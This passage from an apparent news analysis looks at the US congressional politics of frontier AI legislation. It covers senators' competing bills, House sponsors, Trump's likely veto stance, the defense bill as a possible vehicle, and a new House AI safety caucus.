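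At least four Republican senators have supported some kind of action on frontier AI. Josh Hawley sponsored a bill to require testing before deployment. John Thune and Cruz spent the late summer negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, and Todd Young helped write the 2024 roadmap. But they don't want the same law. Cruz wants to displace state rules and limit the Commerce Department, while Hawley's bill would come close to licensing.

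Democrats may not stay united either, and each one who opposes a bill has to be replaced by another Republican. A bill that overrode state laws might win Cruz's vote but lose those of Maria Cantwell and several colleagues. A pause on advanced AI, which Bernie Sanders and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan have called for, would probably lose more Republican votes than it gained Democratic ones.

The House Republican sponsors are Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin on the July bill; Celeste Maloy on the SAFE AI Act; and Nathaniel Moran on the kill switch and incident reporting bills. Mike Lawler cosponsored the milder transparency bill in March. House Democrats can pass a bill without these Republicans, but would need far more Republican votes to override a veto. The sponsors' support matters more as political cover for Republican senators.

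### What Trump might sign

Trump does not appear to have said whether he would sign or veto either House plan, but his statements point toward a veto of both as written. His December 2025 order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that displaces conflicting state laws, while both plans would impose substantial duties and keep stricter state laws. On the day of the accord, he vowed not to "stifle" the technology. According to Basu, the only AI law he asked Congress for that day would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal law.

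The president might accept a bill that made the accord's promises compulsory and overrode state frontier laws. The companies have already agreed to most of the duties, and he could present the law as his own work. To get his signature, Congress would probably have to give up the federal floor that the two House plans share. Many Democrats would refuse to do that, particularly in exchange for duties as light as the accord's.

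Congress is unlikely to override a Trump veto, but it has done so on a defense bill. In December 2020 Trump vetoed that year's NDAA, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. The House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. Many Republicans who normally supported him were unwilling to block a defense bill over technology policy. Trump had also just lost an election, so he had less power over them than he is likely to have in 2027.

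Next year's defense bill is a plausible route for a frontier AI law. Democrats will chair the committees by then, and Cantwell is in line to take the position that would have let Cruz keep such text out. But Congress usually finishes the defense bill in December, so this route would probably take until the end of next year.

### The new caucus and the January calendar

Moran and two Democrats, Don Beyer and George Whitesides of California, are starting a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Newsweek describes it as the first in Congress to focus specifically on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. A caucus is an informal group that can't send a bill to the floor or compel a witness to testify, so it has less formal power than even a weak select committee. But members can join without giving up a committee seat, and its founders have already put their names to several bills. They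 could use the caucus to find out which provisions would attract more Republicans.

Whitesides wants "smart, targeted solutions" and rejects the idea that the only choices are doing nothing and banning AI. This position is broad enough to include the sponsors of both House plans, but the founders will have to be more specific about state law before they can back a particular text.

Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund politicians' campaigns. He said, "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it". The defense bill is some evidence against this, because congressional leaders had just agreed to cut Nvidia off from a very large market. But restricting sales to a rival country is easier than restricting what a company may build at home.

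Amodei expects "an intense time for AI legislation" in the next few months. Schumer's office wants to act in January, but neither Schumer nor the caucus appears to have set a date for a hearing or vote. The committees first need to settle their membership. The companies' 31 January deadline under the accord will probably arrive before any committee has voted on a frontier bill.
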